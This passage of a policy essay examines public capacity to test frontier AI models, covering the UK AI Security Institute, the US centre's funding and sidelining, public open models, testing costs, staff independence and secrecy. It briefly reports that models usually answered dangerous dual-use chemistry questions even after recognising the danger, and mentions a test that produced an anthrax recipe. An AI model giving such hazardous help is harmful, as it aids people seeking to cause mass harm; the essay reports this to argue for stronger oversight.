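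In October the British government added a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever they are, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in London, so they could not easily ignore a British order. But if American officials told them to keep a model in the United States, they would have to break one country's rules, and they would probably obey the Americans.

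The institute's tests would also miss most incidents like the Medicare breach, which happened while an agent was working on something else. The budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate such incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

### The American centre

The US government's AI testing body is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. The Biden administration called it the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026.

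Congress gives the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million government loan. The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times that much funding and more than three times CAISI's staff.

CAISI has had good access to developers' models. In May 2026 it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none, and their agreements with it allowed testing in classified settings. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* found that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website within a week.

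In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre had not resumed publishing by November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre had no permanent head by then, and that two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politicians will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

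The centre had apparently tested one of two Anthropic models days before the administration put export controls on both, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. The centre can still detect hazards, but it has lost much of its ability to disclose them, and it never had the authority to correct them.

Some work linked to the centre still reaches the public through a company. In October Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released 600 realistic chemistry questions, developed with the centre, whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 models answered roughly half of them correctly, and the best about 67%. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. The finding is useful, but Meta bought 49% of Scale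 in 2025, so a public body with so little money is relying on a firm partly owned by an AI developer.

A House bill would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, and that the president's science adviser agrees it could use more. Establishing the centre in law would make it harder to sideline, but developers would not have to hand over their models unless Congress added a power to require it.

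### Computing time and grants

An institute with 100 specialists is limited to the hazards those specialists think to look for. Giving university researchers computing time brings in people with other training. Based on the detection model, this probably helps more than adding checkers whose training is similar to the specialists'.

The National AI Research Resource is the main American attempt to rebuild public research capacity. In 2023, a government task force recommended giving it $2.6 billion over six years to provide researchers with computers, data and software. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024 with far less money, relying partly on computing credits from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Some universities are also pooling their efforts. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026)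 describes a regional group that the White House announced in October.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is larger and has a different purpose. It brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the department's national laboratories to make scientific discoveries with AI, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. AI developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing to it, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column. A laboratory that uses AI to design a battery may happen to find a flaw in the model, but it isn't funded to look for flaws.

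Britain's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended and keeping them under control. The institute says it can provide more than £15 million in grants. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the project's partners. Britain's main public research funder has committed far more to AI, £1.6 billion over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That money covers AI of every kind, from medicine to mathematics.

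Computing time lets outsiders retrain an open model or build a small one from scratch to see how a flaw develops, but it does not let them examine a closed model.

### Public models and a "CERN for AI"

Public bodies could avoid asking for permission by funding their own models. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that open models need support from public money and institutions, because downloadable weights are of little use to someone who can't afford to run them. They also point out that developers make many decisions affecting safety when they choose the training data, before they release the weights.

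Several groups have trained open models on public supercomputers. An international team trained BLOOM on a French one, and the non-profit EleutherAI has used Summit, at a US national laboratory. EleutherAI published the training data for its Pythia models, along with copies of the models saved throughout training. Researchers can therefore find when a Pythia model develops an undesirable behavior and examine the data it had just been trained on, which no outsider can do with ChatGPT.

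None of these models is close to the frontier. Tan and colleagues note that Europe divided its public computing among many projects, often focused on a single language, so none had enough to compete. They also admit that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and underfunded groups cannot keep up with testing and repair. The public models are useful for studying how flaws arise, but they may not have the abilities that made Mythos Preview alarming.

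Some people want countries to pool their money in one AI laboratory, as European governments did for particle physics when they founded CERN in 1954. In the most ambitious proposals, the laboratory would build the world's most capable models under international control, while in others it would study only safety. In 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, compared a plan for very large computing centres to a CERN for AI, but both companies and scientists would use those centres.

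CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Physicists can publish openly because their results are rarely dangerous. A laboratory that built an AI model able to attack computer networks could not safely publish the weights, so it would have to be far more secretive. A laboratory that studied AI safety instead would be much less expensive and could publish much more of its work.

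### Why checking can be cheap

After the first-quarter results of 2026, the *Financial Times* calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the year. Two of them later raised their plans. The public sums are tiny in comparison:

| | Amount | For every $1 million the four companies planned to spend |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | $121 |
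| US centre, including the loan | about $15 million in 2026 | $21 |
| US centre, if it got what Obernolte suggests | $100 million a year | $138 |
| Companies' computing for the Genesis Mission | $2.4 billion in total | $3,310 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the companies' money goes on data centres that serve customers. Testing a model costs less than developing one because a public tester doesn't have to train the model or run it for millions of people. It only has to run the model for long enough to find out what it does.

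The simulated network attack gives an idea of the cost. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt, so ten attempts used at most a billion. At an assumed, fairly high price of $50 per million tokens, the computing for the whole test would cost at most $50,000, while training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the institute's expense would be the salaries of the people who designed the network.

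Some kinds of checking are much more expensive. The institute found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so measuring its full ability would have cost more. Finding out why a model behaves badly may require training several versions of it. No amount of testing can prove that a model is safe, so a public body could miss a hazard whatever its budget.

### Pay and independence

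Staff below senior level at the British institute earn at most £145,000, and many turned down packages worth millions to work there. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty". That has brought in good people, but someone who expects to return to a company in two years may hesitate to embarrass it. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his shares in Anthropic when he joined, which removed one conflict of interest at considerable cost to him.

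Governments could afford to pay specialists more. Employing a hundred of them at £500,000 each would cost £50 million a year, less than the institute's current budget. The obstacle is mainly political, because ministers would find it hard to defend such salaries to nurses.

Dependence on the companies is a more serious problem. Britain's new biosecurity programme for AI will get £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the wider package as a way to cut British dependence on other countries. The credits probably cost the companies much less than £200 million, but researchers who build their work around them will find them hard to give up. Google DeepMind (2025) has also agreed to share models and data with the AI Security Institute and to publish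 joint reports. This may produce better research than either could do alone, but it also makes it harder for the institute to publish harsh findings about the company.

Testers need access to the companies' models, so they cannot avoid some dependence on the companies. A legal right to test the models would help more than refusing the companies' credits, because a company could no longer punish a critical report by withdrawing access. The government could also pay for its own use of the models.

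### Secrecy

Public testers may also keep quiet about hazards. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. In November the Trump administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with the non-profit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

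Some of this secrecy is justified, since nobody should publish the prompts that produced the anthrax recipe. But the Mythos Preview report gave success rates and explained the test's limits without revealing how to attack a network. A law could require a testing body to publish at least that much, and to state how many serious faults developers have not fixed.

The US road safety agency crash-tests cars and publishes the results. It can buy the cars from a dealer, so a manufacturer cannot keep an unflattering result secret by refusing to cooperate. AI testers cannot buy an unreleased model, so they depend on its developer for access.

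### Adding to the race

Public spending could also make AI more dangerous by speeding up its development. The White House website for the Genesis Mission says that America is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win. An international laboratory that built frontier models would be another competitor, and the governments funding it would want results.

Supporters of such a laboratory can answer that it might replace the race if the leading countries agreed to build the most dangerous models only there. This seems unlikely while the American government is trying to win. A laboratory limited to testing and safety research would add much less to the race, but it would still add something, because a developer that learns how to make its model more reliable can sell more of it.

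### Public laboratories in biology

Biology has had public laboratories for far longer than AI has. In the United States they include those of the CDC, the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick and a federal centre that analyses biological evidence for criminal investigations. Britain has laboratories at Porton Down. Scientists at these laboratories can grow a microbe from a sample, read its genes and test whether drugs still work against it. Staff departures from American agencies in 2025 may have weakened this capacity, but it is still much greater than what governments have for AI.

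The public laboratories' main weakness is their limited access to private work. They can examine a virus from a sick patient or samples that police have seized, and government inspectors can visit laboratories registered to hold select agents. But no public laboratory routinely tests what private companies make from other microbes, and biotechnology has no equivalent of the agreements under which AI developers hand over unreleased models.

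Britain's new programme includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, and £65 million for disease surveillance and for drugs and vaccines against priority pathogens. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the government had not yet explained in detail what the laboratory would do. If it tests whether AI models help people make pathogens, it will fill a gap in AI oversight. Private biology laboratories would be no easier to inspect unless Parliament also gave the lab's scientists the right to enter them.
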